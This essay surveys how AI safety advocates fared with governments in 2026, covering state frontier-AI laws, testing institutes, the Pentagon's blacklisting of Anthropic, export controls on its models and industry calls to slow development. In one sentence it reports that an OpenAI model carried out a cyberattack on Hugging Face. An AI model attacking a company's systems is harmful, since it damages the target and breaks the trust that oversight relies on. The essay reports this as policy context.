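With Congress doing little, American safety advocates had their greatest legislative success in the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

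| Law | What large frontier developers must do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027 |
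| Illinois, SB 315 | Meet broadly similar requirements, and undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

Advocates deserve much of the credit for the first two. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the youth movement that co-sponsored SB 1047. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped*, she argues that the vetoed bill made SB 53 possible by getting California's legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI and by leading Governor Newsom to convene a group of experts. Their recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Revanur adds that safety advocates got the law to cover models that companies use internally before releasing them. This matters because the most capable models are often not public.

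Revanur has an obvious interest in showing that a defeat was useful. But her account of California is credible, because the same senator wrote both bills, the same governor decided on them, and the expert group came between them. Her account makes SB 1047 harder to judge, since the bill left behind an organised opposition as well as a successor. The opposition has since raised $125 million for a political fund, Leading the Future. Revanur thinks the fund is wasting its money, because voters already worry about AI and some of the candidates it attacked became better known and raised more money.

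Her evidence on Illinois is thinner. She says that Illinois passed a requirement for outside audits, which California did not, and that each state's law makes the next one easier to pass. That is plausible, but it does not show who persuaded Illinois legislators.

These are modest laws. Revanur concedes that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and she sees the main benefit as giving well-resourced states the ability to act quickly if the federal government does not. Companies also file incident reports only after something has gone wrong. Under the requirements in the table, a state would learn that a model is dangerous but could not keep it off the market. Still, the laws bind companies to promises they could previously drop, which the voluntary commitments made in Seoul never did.

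The federal government could also override the state laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It included some safety rules for frontier models, though a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, notes that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law, including the American testing centre. Advocates may therefore have to choose between the state laws and the federal centre, both of which they helped to create. A better-funded centre could test models in ways no state can, but giving up the state laws for it looks like a bad trade until it has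 some authority over companies.

### Do the institutes still serve their purpose?

The institutes were supposed to help governments understand frontier models and thereby make the models safer. AISI clearly achieves the first aim. It describes three ways to have an effect: keeping officials informed, developing international protocols, and working with companies as an independent technical partner. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers two years of tests on cyber ability, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and influence over people. Few governments had anything like this in 2022.

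The second aim depends on companies' cooperation. AISI is a research body with no power to block a release, and it describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. American companies also choose whether to let NIST's centre test their models. A company that dislikes the results can release the model anyway or stop cooperating. Testers who want to keep their access have a reason to be tactful, and a company can mention a government test in its publicity even if it didn't act on the findings. Testing is still useful, because companies do fix weaknesses that outsiders show them. But the institutes are likely to have the least influence when a company is most eager to release a model quickly.

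By 2026 the American government had noticed this gap but had not closed it. In the spring Transformer pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model, although it had begun trying to influence releases. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the 1 August deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the document still unpublished in September, as concern about the threats grew. That month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing".

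Governments were also falling behind in a more measurable way. By May 2026, AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and at an increasing rate. The American centre's funding had not changed in three years. Even a budget of $100 million would leave it struggling to keep up, because testing more capable models well takes more computing power and more skilled people.

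The best argument for building such capacity anyway comes from Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She expects political interest in AI safety to keep rising and falling, and suggests three kinds of work for the low periods. Advocates can try to persuade officials and the public. They can promote policies that reduce the risk from AI and also serve an existing government goal, provided they are honest about both aims. They can also prepare detailed proposals for when an accident or a startling new AI ability makes politicians want them.

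Bodies like AISI are one of her examples of a policy with two purposes, because a government that wants growth or security also needs to know what AI can do. She recommends preparing for crises for the same reason, since a serious AI-enabled cyberattack would be damaging whatever one thinks about human extinction. Her approach explains why both institutes outlived the political mood that created them. But a body that survives by serving another goal may end up serving mainly that goal, as the American centre illustrates. Its official mission narrowed towards competition and a short list of familiar weapons, while AISI kept its research on loss of control under a security label.

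Events in 2026 were an early test of her advice on preparation. California dropped SB 1047's outside audits, but Illinois legislators could draw on the idea when they wanted a stronger law. In Washington, the opportunity came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day, Obernolte said the incident showed how urgent the testing centre's work was. But at the end of September, all six of the centre's teams were still listed as not hiring.

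## Did government interest turn into military use and control of AI companies?

While the American testing centre still needed staff and a director, the Pentagon was putting AI to use as fast as it could. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. At first sight, this fits Landau-Taylor's prediction that a government convinced that AI matters would arm itself with the technology rather than restrain it.

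The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered seven projects. One would build AI agents to help with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another would give commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any obstacle Congress had not written into law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which amounts to saying that pL is larger than qC in the simple model of racing.

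"Alignment" is the AI safety community's term, so people at the Pentagon had picked up at least the vocabulary of its warnings. But Hegseth's memorandum does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls military AI a race mainly because American companies are improving the technology so quickly, which anyone following the market could have noticed.

The Pentagon was also mainly a customer. Landau-Taylor expected the government to drive research itself and researchers to move to military laboratories. Hegseth planned to spend heavily on computing, but relied on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were already putting into AI. So far the government has militarised the use of frontier models much more than their development.

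### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

In his memorandum, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic had been resisting a similar demand for months. The fullest record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested.

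Anthropic had no general objection to military work. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these limits, because once it had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

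In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei opposed mass surveillance on principle. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was more practical. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

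Hegseth thought the government, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language for such a contract and thought the existing contract had suited everybody.

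Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The formal letters that arrived on 4 March were narrower. Amodei (2026) noted in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that they covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

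### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company had to challenge each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two judges to one (25 September 2026) |
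| Did the Pentagon retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Did it have good reason to fear interference with Claude? | No | Yes |

The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation and that the company had grown more hostile in the press as negotiations went on. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. This is the government's best point, because no commander wants to have to call a supplier during a battle. But the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off and argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged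 update.

Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials also kept discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Congress had written the procurement law for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

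The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's suppliers during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", and Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that distrusted the company could stop buying from it, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also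 worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Two of the judges had already suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability helped justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. People in the AI safety community have long argued for caution on the grounds that nobody fully understands these models. Here the same point helped the government exclude a company that had asked for more caution. The judges may not have learned this from the community, though, since Anthropic itself says its models are unreliable.

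The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work, but Lin's ruling lets other agencies buy it.

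Anthropic drew support in the case from people who are usually on different sides. Saif Khan, who had argued for chip export controls at CSET, signed a brief supporting the company. So did Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and then advised Trump. Retired senior officers and technology trade associations also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

### Any lawful use

Other companies were willing to accept the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols, according to the text in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. But OpenAI also said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated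 decisions such as social credit scores.

The first two are almost the same limits Anthropic had asked for. The Decoder reported that everyone was trying to work out why the Pentagon had accepted them from OpenAI, and thought that "all lawful purposes" left plenty of room to get around them. After criticism, OpenAI added wording that bars the Pentagon from deliberately tracking Americans, even with data it has bought (OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*). If those clauses are binding, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it was willing to give a competitor, which fits Lin's finding of retaliation. If they are not, OpenAI gave up more than its announcement suggested. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to OpenAI.

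In late April, Google agreed to terms allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful governmental purpose". Transformer reported that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the same terms, and that the deal surprised and enraged some Google employees. The same morning, Google dropped out of a Pentagon competition to build swarms of autonomous drones.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office raised concerns about misuse and asked how Congress and the public would learn what the military was doing with the tools.

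When a contract allows any lawful use, only the law limits how the military uses the AI, and Amodei's example of purchased data shows how much the law permits. If Congress banned warrantless bulk purchases of data, the same contracts would forbid them too. Until it does, a company's refusal to accept such terms is one of the few other checks. Anthropic's experience has made refusing look expensive, since the company told the courts that the designation could cost it billions of dollars.

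### The White House request on Mythos

The government's other interventions in 2026 restricted AI, at least for a while. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations access to Mythos so they could find and fix security flaws before attackers did. By the end of the month the White House had asked the company not to widen access, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Transformer.

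The report gave two reasons. Officials apparently feared that Mythos' hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, which is a public safety concern. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the US government and more customers, which amounts to a claim that the government should be served first.

No law backed the request, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. But the company was already in court against the administration and had good reason not to make the relationship worse. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", meaning a system in which companies need the government's permission to release a product. It was informal because the permission had no basis in law, and improvised because officials had not decided which models needed permission or what a company had to do to get it.

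Washington's request to Anthropic lacked the published criteria and right of appeal that come with a statutory licence. It was at most a crude version of the community's idea of licensing frontier models, which Muehlhauser had proposed in 2023.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

In mid-June the government went further and placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, which can carry out long tasks on its own. Anthropic had to disable both models for all users, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*).

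This time the government used a legal power instead of just asking. Kahn still described the rules as opaque and apparently improvised, and noted that officials denied they were licensing AI. The concern again seems to have been hacking. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working with the government on a common way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). Officials were also reportedly drafting voluntary cybersecurity standards, so that companies that met them could expect no objection to a release.

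The two weeks had a lasting effect because companies in Europe and the United States realised that Washington could switch off an American model they depended on. More of them began to consider open models they could run themselves, and the most capable of these are Chinese. The restriction on American AI may therefore have helped the competitors American officials most wanted to hold back.

### Did the government restrain AI?

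These episodes count against the simplest version of Landau-Taylor's prediction. An administration that had called AI regulation a threat to American dominance took two of the country's best models away from their users, though only for two weeks. It did so without waiting for a catastrophe or a new law.

This restraint was limited, however. The government restricted who could use the models, but did not tell Anthropic to stop training new ones. It did not restrict its own use either. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly started using Mythos in April, and the White House was working out how other agencies could do the same. States often guard a technology closely while building up their own supply, as the United States did with nuclear weapons after 1945. Such controls are compatible with militarisation, although they may still prevent some cyberattacks.

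The restraint the AI safety community wanted could apply to dangerous development or to governments' own use of AI. The 2026 record on government use is discouraging. The Pentagon tried to remove the limits on its use of Claude, and when Anthropic refused, it turned to suppliers that had agreed to broader terms.

Some of the pressure for closer ties came from the companies. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, according to a *Financial Times* report that Kahn cites. The stake might have strengthened OpenAI's relationship with the administration before the company sold shares to the public, and headed off a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for the government to take as much as half of each AI company.

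### What drew officials in

The Pentagon calls AI a race, the White House wants access to the best models before anyone else, and officials punish a company that sets conditions. A critic of the community could read this as the militarised state that Landau-Taylor warned about, but the prediction concerned officials whom advocates had convinced. Hegseth, who used the name of effective altruism as an insult, was plainly not one of them.

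The Mythos request is better explained by the model's abilities than by the safety community's warnings about existential risk. Officials got involved after Anthropic briefed them on a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and National Security Agency staff who tested it were reportedly impressed. They could see what it did without reading anything about existential risk. The testing institutes and advisers that the community had helped to put in place may have helped officials understand the model sooner, but if so, they helped them recognise a real danger.

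Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, is a harder case for the community's defenders. In an interview that Transformer reported at the time, he said the "ultimate threat" from AI was that someone might use it to create something ten times worse than Covid. He also said "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Bessent had evidently accepted much of the warning about danger and wanted to race anyway, as the simple model allows. The interview doesn't show where he got either idea.

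The community has closer ties to Anthropic. Anthropic says it led the way in bringing frontier models to classified networks, so people who worried about AI helped the military adopt it. This probably made military use start a little earlier. Eight other companies had signed up by May 2026, so the Pentagon would very likely have obtained these models without Anthropic. Anthropic's origins may also explain why it was the company that refused.

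Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer about the Mythos request, blamed the lack of law. Researchers had warned for years that AI models would come to matter for national security and had proposed many ways for governments to respond. State and federal legislators acted too slowly, and members of the Trump administration dismissed regulation altogether, so officials had to improvise. Hashim accepted that the government should have a say, because he thought companies should not decide alone who gets such capabilities.

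One objection to Hashim's argument is that a licensing law would have given the same officials more power. An administration that tried to ban a company through social media posts might have used a licence to put it out of business. This is a serious worry for anyone who has asked governments to license frontier AI. The court cases offer a partial answer. Lin could strike down one designation because Congress had defined what a supply-chain risk is and Hegseth had ignored the definition. Anthropic could not challenge the White House's request about Mythos, because the government had not formally ordered it to do anything. But the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon under a similar law, so clearer legislation would protect companies and the public only as far as judges will enforce it when officials invoke national security.

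## What should advocates do differently?

People who think the AI safety community's work with governments went wrong disagree about the cause and therefore about the remedy. Someone who blames secrecy wants advocates to speak more openly, while someone who blames partisanship may want them to attract less attention. Each of the main recommendations depends on a belief about what went wrong or about how politics works.

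| Advice | The belief behind it |
|---|---|
| Argue openly about extinction | Advisers hid their real reasons, so nobody built the will for strong measures |
| Present AI as a threat to all humanity | Talk of national security turned a shared danger into a contest |
| Change the agenda as well as its label, and refuse costly wins | Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause |
| Build legitimacy and rely on competent people | The community seemed to want power, so others resisted it |
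| Move money from research to advocacy | Good proposals exist, but too few people promote them |
| Build a mass movement | Experts tried to manage without the public |
| Win state laws one at a time | Congress may act too late, and each law makes the next one easier |

### What advocates should say

The critic who answered Muehlhauser's list of achievements thought that only public argument could create the political will for strong measures. Leicht noticed that Democrats made little effort to protect Biden's executive order from Trump, which supports this view.

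The head of a European think tank made a similar case in 2026, arguing that if officials adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody in government can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. The think tank head had seen about ten organisations that privately feared human extinction prepare a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The organisations worried that senior officials would stop reading at the mention of a danger they did not believe in. Of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI, fewer than 1 per cent explicitly discussed existential risk. If many officials have never heard the argument, their inaction is poor evidence that it fails to persuade.

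There is a little evidence that advocacy can persuade politicians. One campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI persuaded Canadian members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. But hearings don't guarantee a law, and persuasion is slow. Even ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods political scientists have found, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. One meeting with a minister's adviser will usually achieve very little.

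The main risk of open argument, as Landau-Taylor described, is that warning people about AI also advertises its power. The think tank's head accepts that warnings helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, but blames this on advocates who raised the alarm without proposing anything. On this view, officials are less likely to race if they also hear a specific request. But that depends on the request, since Aschenbrenner's very specific request was to race.

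People who draw on Sears's work would add that advocates should talk about humanity's survival rather than the nation's. His cases are their best evidence, but the cases also show that this approach can fail, because leaders who feared their rivals usually ignored such appeals.

A reader of Leicht's essay argued that governments respond to the harm others might do to them, so advocates should instead describe AI as a potential adversary of the state. This could work better than appealing on behalf of humanity or calling for governments to beat China, because even a selfish government has reason to fear AI it can't control.

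Another reader recalled the American scientists who campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. According to the history the reader quoted, they had moral objections to nuclear weapons but found that they could influence policy only by accepting nuclear deterrence, which they had hoped to question. They also relied on their authority as experts, which became a weakness when equally qualified scientists told Congress that a ban might not work. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed a limited test ban in 1963, which gave the campaigners part of what they wanted.

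Leicht thinks advocates have to make such bargains openly. He doubts that renaming AI safety "AI security" will fool anyone in Congress, because people will soon ask what the difference is. Advocates had already added secure data centres and tough export controls to their programme, and neither had ended its association with Democrats. He wants them to decide which of their 2023 recommendations they would give up. He also asks whether a movement that still worries about securitisation and races can honestly call itself a security movement, so his advice is hard to combine with an appeal to all humanity.

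The American testing centre is the best evidence for Leicht's advice, since Republicans backed it once its mission had changed as well as its name. It also shows the risk of following that advice, because the new mission leaves out loss of control. The British institute kept its research on loss of control under its new name, so changing the name can sometimes be enough where ministers were never very hostile.

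### Whom they should persuade

Ngo is concerned more with how much control advocates seek than with their message. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he recommended work that outsiders are less likely to see as a grab for power, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AGI. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI, because he expected evidence of the risks to accumulate and competent people to respond to it.

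Ngo later advised advocates to stop believing that it is their job to ensure that things go well, which he thought might be his most important advice. People who believe this want to control anyone who might spoil their plan, and so provoke the resistance he had described. He would rather they made contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

Events in 2026 partly support Ngo. Officials who despised effective altruism restricted Mythos once they saw what it could do. But competent people can recognise serious dangers and still want to win the AI race, as Kuiken and Bessent both did, and a competent government may race more effectively than an incompetent one. Ngo's advice also depends on convincing evidence arriving before a catastrophe. Leicht doubts that anyone can count on this, since AI "could go well up until it goes really badly".

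The CAIP advocate who criticised Biden's order did not want to wait. He argued that AI companies keep most of the profit from an early release but bear little of the harm, and that laws, unlike more research, can change those incentives. By his estimate, American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and a former colleague thought the ratio was closer to five to one. Congressional staff may have only 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a good paper is useless unless somebody explains it to them. CAIP held more than 400 meetings with staff in two years, and three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills before it ran out of money. The former colleague admitted that nobody really knew how much difference this had made.

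He also offered a calculation. If a life is worth $1 million, a measure with a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth

0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million = $1 trillion,

far more than the $1 billion or so a year that he expected compliance to cost the industry. This is a good argument for rules that reduce the risk. It is a weaker argument for funding more advocacy, because advocacy might also raise the risk. If a campaign has a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 0.15 per cent chance of causing it, the same arithmetic gives an expected loss of $500 billion. With stakes this large, a small mistake about the direction of the effect matters more than the cost of the campaign.

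Funders had some reason for caution, since a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law. CAIP's staff replied that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not safety advocates took part. By the autumn of 2026 they were clearly right, which makes it more reasonable to fund people who know how to talk to both parties. But CAIP had made hiring mistakes, so more money would not necessarily have produced better advocacy.

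In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Celia Ford argues that advocates should look well beyond Congress and form a coalition with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. She says the AI safety community left a vacuum by working behind the scenes, and that lobbyists, populists and a few violent individuals have filled it. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, the main complaints included insularity and overly theoretical arguments.

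Ford's best evidence is the size of the potential audience. An NBC News poll found that voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. But few of the voters who dislike AI will turn out to oppose superintelligence. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

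Ford cites another poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, and she concludes that the cause needs allies. Leicht, whom she interviewed, draws the opposite lesson from the issue's low priority with the public. He fears an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints about AI but drops extinction when laws are written. He also thinks the community could lose its two main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, if it runs a campaign badly.

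Hashim thinks the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state laws would not have stopped a ban on only laws like SB 1047. If he is right, the fight gives Leicht some support, because it shows that a coalition can win without achieving anything for safety advocates.

Violence is a further risk. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the online chat of PauseAI, an activist group that condemned the attack. Ford thinks organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and points out that decades of climate campaigning have not produced the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. That comparison is reassuring, but we can't infer much from one attack about whether a larger movement would prevent or inspire others.

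Mass campaigning also conflicts with Leicht's point that controversial causes do best in Congress when few people are watching. But by 2026 advocates could hardly have avoided public attention, because AI incidents had been in the news for months and industry money was flowing into elections. Keeping quiet would only have left the public argument to others.

### Which victories to accept

Leicht and Sneha Revanur disagree most directly about laws. In his 2025 essay, Leicht advised advocates to refuse "politically poisoned wins", such as the strictest possible enforcement of the surviving safety rules, broad state AI bills, and coalitions against data centres or job losses. He feared that opponents would blame safety advocates for every unpopular clause in such bills and use that against them in the next big fight. He also expected advocates to gain little, since he thought it very unlikely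 that Texas could "meaningfully shape the nature of the singularity". He even suggested that they distance themselves from laws people wrongly associate with them.

Revanur's motto is "If you do everything, you will win." She told 80,000 Hours that advocates often learn which efforts will fail only by trying them, and that part of a law's purpose is to build political power. Her organisation's experience is evidence that a few organised groups can be more useful than a crowd of volunteers. It began as a network of unpaid students but struggled to turn their energy into results. It did better by bringing together groups that already had a stake in AI policy, including conservative family groups, mothers who had lost children to addictive AI companions, and singers worried about voice cloning.

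Leicht treats political credibility as something advocates use up, while Revanur treats it as something that grows with use. The record so far fits Revanur's view better. SB 53 followed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois passed laws of their own. If Leicht were right, we might expect each fight to leave advocates weaker, but they helped stop the moratorium within a year of losing on SB 1047.

But many of the new state duties have barely begun to apply, so there has been little time for resentment to build. Congress could also still override these laws, and her allies might settle for protections that matter only to them. She says her organisation keeps "very clear internal bright lines" to avoid this. Leicht's warning is more convincing for broad bills full of unrelated rules than for narrow laws on frontier models. His Texas example also fits California poorly, where several of the leading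 companies are based.

### New calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies began asking governments to help slow AI down, which tested several of these recommendations in practice. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated AI development" to mean AI doing the research that produces better AI.

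The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the letter, stressed this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and added that the number of signatures showed how frightened many employees were. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories might have had recent regulation in mind. The government had just suspended Anthropic's models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

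The signatories avoided several earlier mistakes. They argued in public, asked for an international effort rather than an American victory, and wanted the tools ready before a crisis. But their central request did not mention extinction, so it was less direct than advocates of plain speaking would like. They also belonged to the same small group of companies that outsiders already distrusted.

Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on reducing the risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed a system of government approval and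 wanted product liability lawsuits over harm to discipline the industry. He also said "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Sacks's proposal overlaps with the community's, since Muehlhauser's 2023 list included clearer liability. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can act only after someone is harmed, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

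At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei thought the accord encouraged steps like the ones he had proposed. But the companies had made voluntary promises before, which had not been enough to prevent the present worry. An administration that wants to avoid binding rules can also cite such an accord as a reason not to pass any.

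Amodei then asked for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test and audit the models;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's;
- a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one;
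- the government could block training that was too risky.

Anthropic had already started to follow some of these rules. It was working with evaluators inside the company and had a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei had also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company that accepts a restriction before asking the government to impose it on competitors gives outsiders better evidence of its motives than a statement would. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that outsiders can't tell concern from ambition, though a company gives up much less by waiting 14 days than by waiting 60 to 90.

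### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were steering regulation to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Vance had made much the same accusation in Paris. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reported that Amodei's ideas had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

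Critics who wanted more regulation had been just as suspicious in September. Dave Karpf argued that the public should take Amodei only seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Timothy Noah called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026).

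Some parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A waiting period would first bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The CAIP advocate also answered the common worry that only giant companies can afford regulation by arguing that a company that spends a billion dollars on training a model can spend a million on an audit. But slowing everyone down tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and a company that helps write the rules can fit them to what it already does.

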